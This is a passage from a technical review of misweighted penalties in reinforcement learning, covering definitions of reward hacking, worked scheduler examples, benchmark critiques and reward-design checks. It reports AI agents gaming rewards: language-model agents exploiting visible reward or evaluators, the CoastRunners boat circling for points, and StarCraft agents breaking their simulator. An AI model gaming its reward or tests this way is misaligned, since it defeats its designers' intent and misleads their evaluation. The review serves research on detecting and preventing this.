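The divergence has to compare the situations the agent reaches as well as its individual choices. In the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that usually gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy, because the proxy penalises the cost of treatment. Over many decisions these small reductions add up and push the patient's typical glucose level far outside the healthy range. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise trace many failures to designers misjudging how small rewards accumulate.

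Liu and colleagues come closest to addressing wrong weights directly. One version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities with uncertain weights. It trains the agent to do well under the least favourable weights consistent with the assumed correlation. The method lost some of its advantage when the researchers scored it with quantities the proxy had left out. A reward that is wrong only in its weights omits no quantities, so it should suit the method better, but the reported tests use proxies with replaced or missing terms.

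One later result concerns capability in the form of longer training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired the flawed proxies by learning a correction from comparisons between pairs of runs, using the true reward in place of a human judge. When they trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer than before, performance held up or improved in the traffic and epidemic tasks. In the glucose task it eventually got worse, so the correction there was adequate only for shorter training.

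### Larger language models

Recent experiments with language models also disagree about the effect of capability, although they test flawed rewards in general rather than small penalties. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converts classic grid-world safety tasks into text. Even before reinforcement learning, models earned high visible reward while doing poorly on a hidden safety score, and training widened the gap. The pattern held for models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that a model that starts out competent settles on a rewarding strategy before it discovers a safer one.

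*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold, which is closer to the sudden shifts reported in 2022. In its test environment, visible exploitation appeared only in models above a certain size that also showed a measurable understanding of the evaluator and how to exploit it.

*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents. It compares an agent's program on tests the agent can see and on hidden tests of the same specification. Weak and strong models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models did much better on the hidden ones. Even the strongest still did somewhat worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

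Part of the reason may be that coding agents don't face the same trade-off. A program that meets the whole specification also passes the visible tests, so a strong model can earn full marks by doing the job properly, whereas a scheduler whose penalty is below the break-even point has to break the constraint to earn the most reward.

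## Is an agent that breaks a cheap constraint hacking its reward?

*Reward hacking* usually means earning a high score on the training reward while doing badly by the designer's standard. People disagree about whether the term fits a scheduler that finishes jobs late because the penalty for lateness is low.

Under a broad definition, an agent that breaks a lightly penalized constraint is hacking its reward. Pan and colleagues define reward hacking as the gaming of misspecified rewards, and they count misweighting as one kind of misspecification. A forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, includes any high-scoring strategy that the developers would have preferred not to reward. It separates this from "task gaming", in which a language model cheats on a task described to it in words. The scheduler receives no instructions in words, so only the reward matters here.

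The opposing view is that the scheduler exploited nothing. The designer knew that jobs could finish late and set a penalty for it, and the agent accepted that penalty whenever the saving was larger. If the result is bad, the designer chose the wrong penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as exploiting a loophole instead of solving the intended task, and a penalty the designer set deliberately is hardly a loophole. Yet one of its examples is a drone that earns reward for covering users while draining its battery dangerously. If the reward includes a small deduction for battery use, the drone, like the scheduler, is accepting a penalty its designer set in exchange for a larger gain.

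The boat-racing game CoastRunners, one of 26 cases that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect in *AI Finds A Way*, had a clearer loophole. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race and did not foresee the circling. The scheduler's designer, by contrast, had anticipated late jobs, so only their number could be unexpected.

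Even this contrast is a matter of degree. Dharna and colleagues think that on a track without the lagoon, the boat would probably not have learned to circle. A scheduler's late jobs similarly depend on the grids it faces. A large enough reward for finishing might also have kept the boat on course, in which case the original reward gave finishing too little weight. DeepMind (2020) places unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from a brilliant move in the board game Go to a robot's flipping of a Lego block it was supposed to stack, and knows of no objective way to tell good solutions from bad ones.

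### Hackable pairs of rewards

Cassidy Laidlaw, presenting *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, remarked that "you kind of know it when you see it". Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, A and B, such that

- B has a higher expected return than A under the proxy
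- B has a lower expected return than A under the true reward

Switching from policy A to policy B then raises the proxy return during training but lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, meaning that no improvement on the proxy can lower the true return.

One of their examples of misweighting is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 point for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, but the proxy gives 1 point for each. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the two rewards are unhackable. They become hackable if the kitchen's true value is 3 points, because cleaning the attic and bedroom then earns more than cleaning the kitchen alone under the proxy (2 points to 1) but less under the true reward (2.5 points to 3).

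The original values are safe only because the robot can't choose at random. Suppose it could clean the kitchen with 90% probability. This would earn 0.9 points on average under the proxy and 1.8 under the true reward. Always cleaning the attic earns 1 point under both, so it scores higher than the kitchen option under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every task with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem holds for every such task because a policy's return is always a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state.

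### Why two weightings disagree

The scheduler's reward shows the reason with only two terms. Let p be the penalty for a late job in the proxy and q the larger penalty in the true reward. If a change of policy raises the saving by ΔS and the share of late jobs by ΔL, then

- change in proxy reward = ΔS − p × ΔL
- change in true reward = ΔS − q × ΔL

The change raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward whenever ΔS / ΔL, the extra saving per extra late job, lies between p and q. If every trade-off is available, some change falls in that gap, however narrow it is.

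Take the three-type workload again, with savings of 0.4, 1.8 and 5.0 points. Suppose the proxy penalty is 5.5 and the true penalty is 6. No job is worth finishing late under either, so both rewards have the same best policy. They still disagree about worse policies:

| Policy | Share of jobs late | Saving per job | Reward at a penalty of 5.5 | Reward at a penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs on time | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
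| 15% of the 0.4 type late | 5% | 0.02 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| All of the 5.0 type late | 33% | 1.67 | −0.17 | −0.33 |

Moving from the second row to the third saves about 5.8 points per extra late job, which lies between the two penalties.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still applies when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy are considered. The table shows why. If the scheduler follows the second or third row for one job in a hundred and finishes the rest on time, all the losses shrink a hundredfold and the disagreement remains, though it is now over less than a thousandth of a point per job. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice.

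Restricting the available policies can remove the disagreement. If the scheduler must treat all jobs of a type alike, without random choices, it has eight possible policies. Between any two of them, the extra saving per extra late job is never between 5.0 and 6.4 points, so penalties of 5.5 and 6 rank all eight identically. Even with this restriction, the best policy under a proxy penalty of 1 runs the 1.8 and 5.0 types late, while the best policy under a true penalty of 6 runs everything on time.

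Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is a second reward that is unhackable with the first but doesn't rank all the policies the same way as the first. The second reward may treat some policies as equally good. With a proxy penalty of exactly 5.0, for example, the eight-policy scheduler neither gains nor loses proxy reward by running the 5.0 type late. That pair of rewards counts as unhackable, although an agent could settle on the late policy and lose 0.33 points of true reward per job.

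### Comparing the agent with an existing scheduler

Laidlaw and colleagues object that a test can't identify bad proxies if almost every proxy fails it. They want a definition that excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and that sets a level of true reward below which the outcome counts as hacking.

The definitions of a proxy and of reward hacking both use a base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. A proxy is hackable if an optimal policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy.

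For the late jobs, the answer then depends on what the operator was using before. Suppose the proxy penalty is 1 and the true penalty is 6, so the best policy under the proxy finishes two-thirds of jobs late and averages −1.73 points of true reward per job. The correlations below again assume that ordinary differences between jobs have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Base policy | Correlation of the two rewards | True reward of the base policy | True reward after optimising the proxy | Reward hacking? |
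|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes 1% of jobs late at random | 0.89 | −0.04 | −1.73 | Yes |
| Finishes half of jobs late at random | 0.35 | −1.80 | −1.73 | No |

The agent and its reward are the same in both rows. An operator who replaced a punctual scheduler is worse off, while one who replaced a chaotic scheduler is slightly better off, even though two-thirds of the jobs are now late. With a proxy penalty of 5.5, the best policy finishes every job on time and beats both base policies, so this definition does not count it as hacking. The pair is still hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

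The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues also doesn't require the proxy reward to rise. The data-centre scheduler that missed a quarter of its deadlines probably earned less training reward than the rule that kept jobs local. If the operator dislikes late jobs enough, the scheduler could still count as reward hacking, because it trained on the proxy and served the operator worse than the rule did, although most people would call that a failure to learn.

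### A price or a sanction?

Legal scholars have long argued about a similar question, whether a fine is a punishment or a fee. In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) set out to connect the two ideas. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a digest of the article in the magazine *Regulation*, defines a sanction as a penalty for doing what the law forbids and a price as a payment for doing what it permits.

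With a sanction, the penalty jumps as soon as someone crosses a line, usually by more than enough to deter most people, so moving the line changes behaviour more than a moderate change in the fine does. A price usually involves no such jump. People weigh each purchase against its price, so many of them respond when the price changes.

A penalty for late jobs has the form of a sanction, since a job one minute late incurs all of it and a job one minute early incurs none. In the three-type example, a penalty above 5.0 points also works like a sanction, and raising it from 6 to 7 changes nothing. Below 5.0, the agent compares the penalty with the saving on each type of job, as a buyer would compare a price with a benefit. The designer may have meant to forbid lateness, but the agent earns more reward by finishing a job late whenever the saving exceeds the penalty.

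The two purposes require different penalties. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, explains that a payment for permitted harm should match the victim's loss, whereas a deterrent has to exceed the injurer's gain. For the scheduler, the loss is what the operator loses when a job is late, and the gain is the saving that sets the break-even penalty. Suppose the operator loses 3 points per late job. With a penalty of 3, the agent runs the 5.0 type late, and the operator comes out 2 points ahead each time. If the operator has promised never to be late, the penalty must exceed 5.0, regardless of the 3-point loss.

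Cooter's 1984 article also offers a rule for choosing between a sanction and a price, according to the digest in *Regulation*. Officials should use a sanction when they know the right level of an activity but can't measure the harm in each case, and a price when they can measure the harm but don't know the right level. By this rule, an operator who wants at most 1% of jobs late, but can't say how much harm one late job does, should use a sanction, yet a weighted sum requires the operator to set a price.

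A fixed penalty is also the same whether a broken machine delayed a job or the agent held it back to save money, unless the designer writes separate terms. This makes it more like a price, which depends only on the harm, than a legal sanction, which usually depends on the offender's state of mind.

### What one number cannot rank

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward can reproduce a designer's ranking of all policies only if the ranking follows a fixed weighted sum of the quantities involved.

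A limit instead ranks every policy within it above every policy over it. It ranks the policies within the limit by how much they save, and the rest by how close they come to complying. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward gives this ranking except in special cases, such as when every policy complies.

Suppose the limit is 20% of jobs late and only the 5.0 type runs late. The operator would rank a late share of 20% first, no late jobs second and a late share of 33% last. With a fixed penalty p, each policy's score is (5.0 − p) × its late share. The 20% policy therefore always scores between the other two, or ties with them when p is 5.0.

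A single-number reward also cannot put deadlines strictly first and use savings only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies rewards made of several numbers compared in order of priority. Such rewards do not satisfy the continuity axiom of standard utility theory, which implies that a small enough risk of a bad outcome is worth taking for an attractive enough gain.

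Despite these results, a penalty can still produce punctual behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that for every deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal, and finishing every job on time is one such policy. They care about the full ranking of policies because training in complex tasks rarely reaches the best one, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

### What the label changes

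Whether the late jobs count as reward hacking matters mainly because the answer affects where people look for a remedy. Someone who suspects a loophole will search the simulator and the reward code for a mistake, such as an error that keeps late jobs from reaching the penalty term. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases in a similar way. If an agent exploits a flawed reward, researchers usually have to change what earns reward, and if it exploits the environment, they have to fix a bug or enforce a constraint they had left implicit.

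They call the boundary between the two fuzzy, and one of their cases crosses it. Agents in the strategy game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recovered over time. The agents let the shields recover so they could damage them again. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

If the penalty works as written, the designer won't find a bug in it. The designer then has to ask the operator how much carbon or money a late job must save to be justified. The operator may want a higher penalty, or may decide that the savings were worth the late jobs.

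Some operators will say that no saving justifies a missed deadline. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, call an entitlement inalienable if the law forbids its sale, even to a willing buyer. The equivalent for a scheduler is to take the choice away from the agent. The data-centre simulator already overrides the agent and sends a waiting job to its home site, but only once the deadline has passed. If the override took effect while there was still time to finish the job, the agent could no longer miss a deadline just by waiting.

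## How can a badly weighted reward be told from a badly trained agent?

An agent that keeps breaking a constraint may have learned what its reward favours, or it may have failed to learn it. The behaviour can look the same in both cases. Raising the penalty makes sense if violations earn reward, but it may achieve nothing if the agent is already losing reward through its violations.

The designer can compare the agent's policy with one that respects the constraint by running both under the same conditions and scoring them on the reward used in training. If the violating policy scores higher, the reward favours violations over that compliant policy, and its weights are wrong. If the violating policy scores lower, the training failed because the agent missed a better policy. By this test, the data-centre scheduler of Guillen-Perez and colleagues was probably badly trained, because it seems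 to have earned less reward than a rule with almost no late jobs.

### What the test can get wrong

An agent's loss to a compliant policy is more reliable evidence than a win, because it proves that the agent's policy isn't the best, however crude the compliant policy is. It doesn't prove that the weights are right, though. Suppose the workload is the one in which finishing late saves 0.4, 1.8 or 5.0 points, and the penalty is 1 where the operator wanted 6. An agent that runs only the 0.4 type late loses 0.2 points per job on average, while finishing everything on time loses nothing. The training has clearly failed, but the weights are wrong too. The best policy at that penalty runs two-thirds of the jobs late, so better training would make this agent miss more deadlines.

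Whether an agent outscores a compliant policy depends heavily on how good that policy is. A scheduler might gain so much from moving jobs to cleaner grids that it outscores a rule that never moves anything, even if every late job lowers its score. One solution is to build the compliant policy from the agent itself by overriding only the decisions that lead to violations. If the agent scores lower with these overrides, the violations were increasing its reward.

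The designer also has to apply the discount factor from training when adding up rewards. In the grid world from *Q-Learning Lab*, where agents head for pits, the goal is eight steps from the start and the nearest pit is four. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy changes at a pit reward of 7.774, but without discounting the threshold would be 9.6. At a pit reward of 9, a designer who used undiscounted totals would therefore blame the training, even though the agent had found the best policy for its reward.

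The paper describes a mistake in the other direction in its own initial analysis, which interpreted agents heading for a pit worth +5 as reward hacking. From the start state, the pit was worth only about 4.0 points and the goal was worth 6.38, so the reward favored the goal.

In a long task, the discounted total reward from the first step mostly reflects the beginning of the run, so starting both policies from many points along the run and averaging the results gives a better comparison. The score should also include any reward rescaling, clipping or bonus for randomness used in training.

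When two policies earn similar rewards, random variation can change which one scores higher. Testing both on the same sequence of jobs, prices and weather prevents differences in those conditions from affecting the comparison. Training several agents from different random seeds shows whether the failure is typical.

Finally, the compliant policy has to be one the agent could have followed. If that policy relies on information or actions the agent lacks, it may score higher more because of how the task was designed than because the agent was badly trained.

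### A benchmark where violations save very little

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide a clear case in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* Their benchmark, RLScale-Bench, simulates a web service running on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs on computer clusters. Every 15 seconds, an agent can add or remove up to two copies of the service, called replicas, keeping the total between one and ten. Too few replicas make responses slow or cause errors, and a step counts as a violation if response time or errors exceed their limit.

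The reward deducts 0.01 points per replica per step and 1 point per violation. Dropping from ten replicas to one therefore saves at most 0.09 points per step and is worthwhile only if it causes violations in fewer than 9% of steps.

The researchers trained six algorithms on this reward, with five random seeds each, using traffic that varied between 30 and 250 requests a minute. DDPG settled on a single replica in every seed. It had 792 violations on the training traffic and up to 989 on other patterns. PPO had about 13 violations on the training traffic.

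These counts can't be right as described. According to both the paper and its appendix, each test lasts 240 steps. The paper counts each step at most once, so no count can exceed 240. The tests may have been longer. According to the appendix, one replica reaches full processor load at about 136 requests a minute. Traffic that climbs steadily from 50 to 250 requests a minute exceeds that level 57% of the time, and the benchmark's regular waves between 50 and 200 exceed it 45% of the time. If an overloaded replica always causes a violation, DDPG's counts of 989 and 754 on those two patterns both imply tests of about 1,700 steps, or seven hours.

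The reported costs don't match the stated price of a replica either, but they are roughly proportional to the number of replicas. Dividing each cost by DDPG's gives an approximate average number of replicas, from which the training reward can be calculated. The table shows the points lost on the training traffic under both test lengths. The "rule" in the table is Kubernetes' standard autoscaler, which adjusts the number of replicas to keep processor use near 70%.

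| Controller | Average replicas | Violations | Points lost, 240 steps | Points lost, 1,700 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11 | 65 |
| Rule | 2.9 | 10.8 | 18 | 60 |
| PPO | 3.3 | 12.6 | 20 | 68 |
| A2C | 3.8 | 12.9 | 22 | 78 |
| DQN | 3.3 | 31.2 | 39 | 87 |
| Always ten replicas | 10 | about 0 | 24 | 170 |
| DDPG | 1 | 791.9 | 794 | 809 |

DDPG does worse than every other policy in the table, including the wasteful one that always keeps ten replicas. The comparison with the ten-replica policy is the most useful because the agent could easily have followed that policy, whereas the autoscaler can change the number of replicas by more than two at once, which the agent cannot do. With the same number of violations, DDPG would beat the ten-replica policy only if the test lasted more than 8,800 steps. Its violations are therefore a training failure, whatever the true length of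 the tests.

The smaller gaps are less informative. PPO's violation count had a standard deviation of 12.8 across five seeds, which gives a standard error of nearly 6, so the results don't show whether PPO or the rule leads to fewer violations. SAC beats the rule in a test of 240 steps but not in one of 1,700.

The result also depends on the traffic used in the test. With steady traffic of about 100 requests a minute, DDPG had only 0.9 violations at half the rule's cost. The replicas it saved were worth at least 2.4 points, so running a single replica scored higher than the rule. A designer who tested DDPG only on steady traffic would conclude that the reward favours running one replica, but that is false for the traffic the agent trained on.

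### Why the training failed

Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the algorithm and the task. DDPG produces a continuous number between −1 and 1, which the software converts into one of five changes in the number of replicas. Small changes in the output usually have no effect, but a tiny change at the boundary between two options has a large effect. This gives the algorithm little guidance on how to improve. The researchers add that 50,000 training steps is few for algorithms of this type, and leave a test with longer training to later work.

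The results for TD3, a close relative of DDPG, suggest that the reward was not at fault. The paper reports that some TD3 seeds learned working policies while others degenerated. TD3 averages 60% as many violations as DDPG on every traffic pattern, and its average cost matches three runs with one replica and two with ten. Apparently three of the five seeds got stuck at the minimum and two at the maximum. All five trained on the same reward, so the reward can't explain why they ended up at opposite extremes.

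But the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. SAC also produces continuous numbers and used the same conversion, yet it had the fewest violations on the training traffic. The researchers credit its bonus for randomness, which kept it trying different actions. The reward included service quality, at a weight that made DDPG's policy one of the worst available, yet the researchers present DDPG's result as a warning against minimising cost without regard to service quality.

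### Checks before training

A designer can catch many badly weighted rewards before training. The easiest check is to show the operator the reward's exchange rates in familiar units. In RLScale-Bench, one violation counts as much as 100 replica-steps, so the designer would ask the operator whether avoiding 15 seconds of poor service is worth running one replica for another 25 minutes.

Writing this down also reveals an error in the appendix, which describes $0.01 per replica per step as close to a cloud price of $0.04 an hour for one processor core. A step lasts 15 seconds, so $0.01 per step is $2.40 an hour, sixty times the cloud price. If a replica uses one core and avoiding a violation really is worth $1, then at the cloud price it would be worth running an extra replica for up to 25 hours to avoid one, rather than 25 minutes.

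The designer can also calculate the most that a violation could ever save. If the penalty is larger, any violations must be unavoidable or due to poor training. The calculation has to include everything the agent would otherwise do to prevent the violation. In RLScale-Bench, violations can be worthwhile even though the agent can save at most 0.09 points per step. Suppose the agent needs three spare replicas to get through a burst of traffic without a violation. Keeping them lowers the reward by 0.03 points at every step, including the quiet ones. If bursts come less than once every 33 steps, or about eight minutes, and each would cause one violation, the best policy is not to keep the spares. Some of the remaining violations by PPO and the rule on bursty traffic could be of this kind, and only the operator can decide whether they are acceptable.

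Another check is to write down a few possible runs, rank them by hand, and see whether the reward gives the same ranking. Knox and colleagues propose this as one of eight checks, which also include the indifference points used in their audit of driving rewards. They also look for quantities that the reward omits or counts twice, and for terms that reward a particular way of doing the task instead of its outcome. At least 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed had such terms, including penalties for changing lanes. These terms can alter the effective penalty even when its weight stays the same. If moving away from a pedestrian requires a lane change, for example, a penalty for changing lanes reduces how much more reward the agent gets for avoiding the collision than for causing it.

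### Measuring agreement with human rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the ranking check into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of runs, the reward ranks the same pairs by their discounted totals, and the coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that only the reward scores as ties, and Y counts pairs that only the person does. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change it, and nobody needs to know the true reward or train an agent.

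Their example has a driving reward that gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, which is more than the parked car gets. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

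The single disagreement reveals that the penalty is too small, and it disappears only when a crash scores below −90. The coefficient is 0.67 whether a crash scores −50 or −89, because it counts disagreements without measuring their size. The coefficient can also be misleadingly high when most of the comparisons are easy. With 12 runs there are 66 pairs, and one wrong pair would still leave a coefficient of 0.97. To find a penalty that is too small, a designer should therefore include pairs in which one run breaks the constraint and saves a lot by doing so, and should examine each disagreement separately.

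In a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water, coefficients from 12 well-chosen runs correlated highly with those from 1,200. Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of reward functions. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 93% when they also saw the coefficients.

Setting weights from scratch is harder than choosing between two finished rewards. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested this task with another group of 11 practitioners, who tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. All 11 could watch 15 pairs of video clips, see which clip in each pair an expert preferred, and check the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six of them also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on those six people's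 final rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the standard error in each group was about 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Tuning was still slow, taking an average of 44 changes to the weights with the coefficient and 50 without it. The researchers therefore developed a version of the coefficient that a computer can maximise directly, and used it to learn a reward from the expert's preferences. In three standard simulations, this method matched or beat the usual way of learning from preferences. But it needs enough suitable comparisons, because a learned reward can also undervalue a violation that rarely appears in the expert's examples.

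### Checks after training

A trained agent's total reward is weak evidence of whether it obeys the constraint. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends recording every run in full and listing each term of the reward separately, because the total goes up when an agent games the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly advises logging the real measures of success separately from the training reward. For a scheduler, these are the number of late jobs, the total number of jobs, and the dollars and kilograms saved.

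With these records, the designer can compare the agent's savings per extra violation with the penalty. DDPG used fewer replicas than the autoscaler, which saved it about 4.6 points over 240 steps, or 32 points over 1,700 steps. It had 781 more violations, so it saved between 0.006 and 0.04 points for each one, while the penalty was 1. An agent that is exploiting a small penalty should instead save more per violation than the penalty, and its total reward should rise along with its violations.

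The comparison also needs a well-tuned simple rule. Zhang and colleagues argue that many reported successes of reinforcement learning in resource management may come from comparisons with badly tuned rules. Their rule-based autoscaler cost less on all six traffic patterns than every learned policy except DDPG, which ran a single replica, and it had no violations on three of the patterns. It did worse on sudden bursts, with 30 violations to PPO's 13.7, although PPO cost 24% more. A rule that reacts only after traffic has risen is a weak baseline for bursts, and a policy that keeps spare replicas would be a better one.

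If the scores are still too close to distinguish, the designer can start a new round of training from the compliant policy. If the agent gradually abandons that policy while its reward rises, it has learned that violating the constraint earns more reward. If it stays compliant and scores higher than the original, the first round of training was at fault. Raising the penalty step by step and retraining gives further evidence but takes more computing time.

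### Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

These checks all require someone to measure violations. When the true outcome is rarely visible, another option is to look for unusual behaviour. Pan and colleagues built a test for this, called Polynomaly, using their traffic and epidemic simulators. A detector receives a trusted policy, which people have verified as acceptable, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic.

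Their detectors run the unknown policy and repeatedly compute how likely each possible action is under both policies in the same situation. They measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities each time, and the score is either the average or the range of these distances over the run. The researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a problematic policy scores higher than an acceptable one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

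| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies | Problematic | AUROC, average distance | AUROC, range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Traffic merge, too small an area measured | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic merge, wrong quantity | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Epidemic, missing political cost | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

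The average distance uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the range uses the Hellinger distance, two standard ways to compare probability distributions. No detector did well on every task. The average worked best on the two tasks with wrong weights but was close to guessing on the last two in the table.

The results for wrong weights come from very few policies. Each of those tasks had only three acceptable policies, so 81.0% means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly, and 88.9% means 24 of 27. The paper also reports the F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. On the merge task with wrong weights, the detectors' best F-1 score was 0.824, the same as flagging all ten policies would give.

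A large distance from the trusted policy can't by itself distinguish a badly trained agent from one that has found an improvement, because both may behave oddly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared a safe policy, one trained on a flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward in each of four grid worlds. It then looked for any weight on closeness to the safe policy that would rank the agent trained on the true reward above the other two. In many cases no such weight existed, because a weight strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the improvement.

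A small distance isn't conclusive either. In Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose simulation, comparing individual actions would largely miss the small insulin reductions, but comparing the glucose levels that each policy produces makes the difference obvious.

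## Why not simply make the penalty very large?

If an agent misses deadlines because the penalty for a late job is too small, the operator could multiply the penalty by a hundred. In theory, this does no harm if the operator wants no violations and the agent can avoid them all, because every penalty above the break-even point then leads to the same best policy.

Agents trained with very large penalties often obey the constraint but do the rest of their task badly, and some stop doing it altogether.

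### What happens as the penalty rises

Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, calculated how large a penalty should be, then trained agents with a tenth of that value and with ten times that value. In their simulation, three agents have to cover three landmarks without coming too close to one another. Covering the landmarks earns 10 points, and a collision ends the episode with a penalty. By their theorem, the penalty must outweigh those 10 points even at the last step, when discounting has shrunk it most. With a discount factor of 0.99 and at most 25 steps, this requires no more than about 12.9 points, and they used 12.5. A second version of the task rewards agents for making few moves and has no discounting, so any penalty above 10 is enough, and they used 10.5.

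At a tenth of these values, the agents collided more often. At ten times these values, they still avoided collisions, but in the first task they failed to cover the landmarks more often and took longer, and in the second they made more moves. Each result comes from three seeds. The theorem sets no upper limit on the penalty, so a penalty of 125 has the same best policy as 12.5. The worse results must therefore come from training, even though each agent started from a policy it had learned on an easier version of the task.

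In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of penalties, with eight coefficients from 0.00001 to 100, on five simulated robots. The robots had to move well while keeping their average motor torque below 0.4. Coefficients up to 0.1 usually gave high reward but many violations, while 1, 10 and 100 usually gave fewer violations but lower reward. No value suited all five robots. With the two smallest coefficients, the robot Ant scored about 4,000 and HalfCheetah about 7,500, whereas 0.1 worked well for Swimmer.

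Even the large coefficients didn't guarantee compliance. Violations in HalfCheetah fell quickly at first, then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 training steps. Hu and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which combines a learning agent with an evolving population of controllers. The method selects these controllers on reward alone, and the agent learns from their experience, so the late rise may not occur in ordinary training.

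In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) tried 50 random weightings for a simulated motorway driver, with ten training runs for each. The car had to drive near its desired speed, keep right when traffic allowed, and change lanes at most twice in ten seconds. Every weighting produced either a fast car with many violations or a slow car with few. Another method, which removed forbidden actions from the car's options, produced a fast car with no violations, so the task itself didn't force this trade-off.

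Part of the problem may be that the penalties didn't match the rules. The reward deducted points for every lane change, including the two the rule allowed, and for every step outside the right-hand lane, even when traffic justified leaving it. Raising those penalties discourages much permitted driving as well as the violations.

*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark built on the video game Doom, gives the fullest set of numbers, testing four penalties on six tasks. Each cell shows the reward collected, then the cost, which measures violations before the penalty multiplies them.

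| Task | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver weapons without overloading | 16.40 / 9.09 | 3.86 / 1.64 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Collect items without touching lava | 128.61 / 92.23 | 42.30 / 19.13 | 25.93 / 6.00 | 17.64 / 2.12 |
| Collect remedies, avoid hazardous items | 94.94 / 50.49 | 57.04 / 23.06 | 18.30 / 6.03 | 0.00 / 0.03 |
| Shoot enemies, spare bystanders | 109.61 / 41.34 | 86.67 / 33.23 | 64.79 / 24.60 | 30.41 / 8.55 |
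| Descend a cave without injury | 609.65 / 408.35 | 441.61 / 399.14 | 196.93 / 2.29 | 203.46 / 1.20 |
| Blow up barrels, spare creatures | 35.27 / 13.25 | 27.93 / 10.28 | 18.39 / 6.37 | 0.57 / 0.20 |

Only the cave task's results resemble what the theory predicts. Its cost drops sharply when the penalty rises from 0.5 to 1, and raising it to 2 changes little. In the first and third tasks, the agent stops doing anything useful at a penalty of 2.

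The range of useful penalties can be narrow or missing. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents in SafeLife, a grid game where they must remove some patterns without disturbing others. The exact penalty made little difference below about 0.35. Above that, the agents soon gave up the task, and the damage fell only after their performance had dropped. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest that kept at least 75% of the unpenalised return. In a task called CarGoal, even the smallest penalty pushed the return below that threshold.

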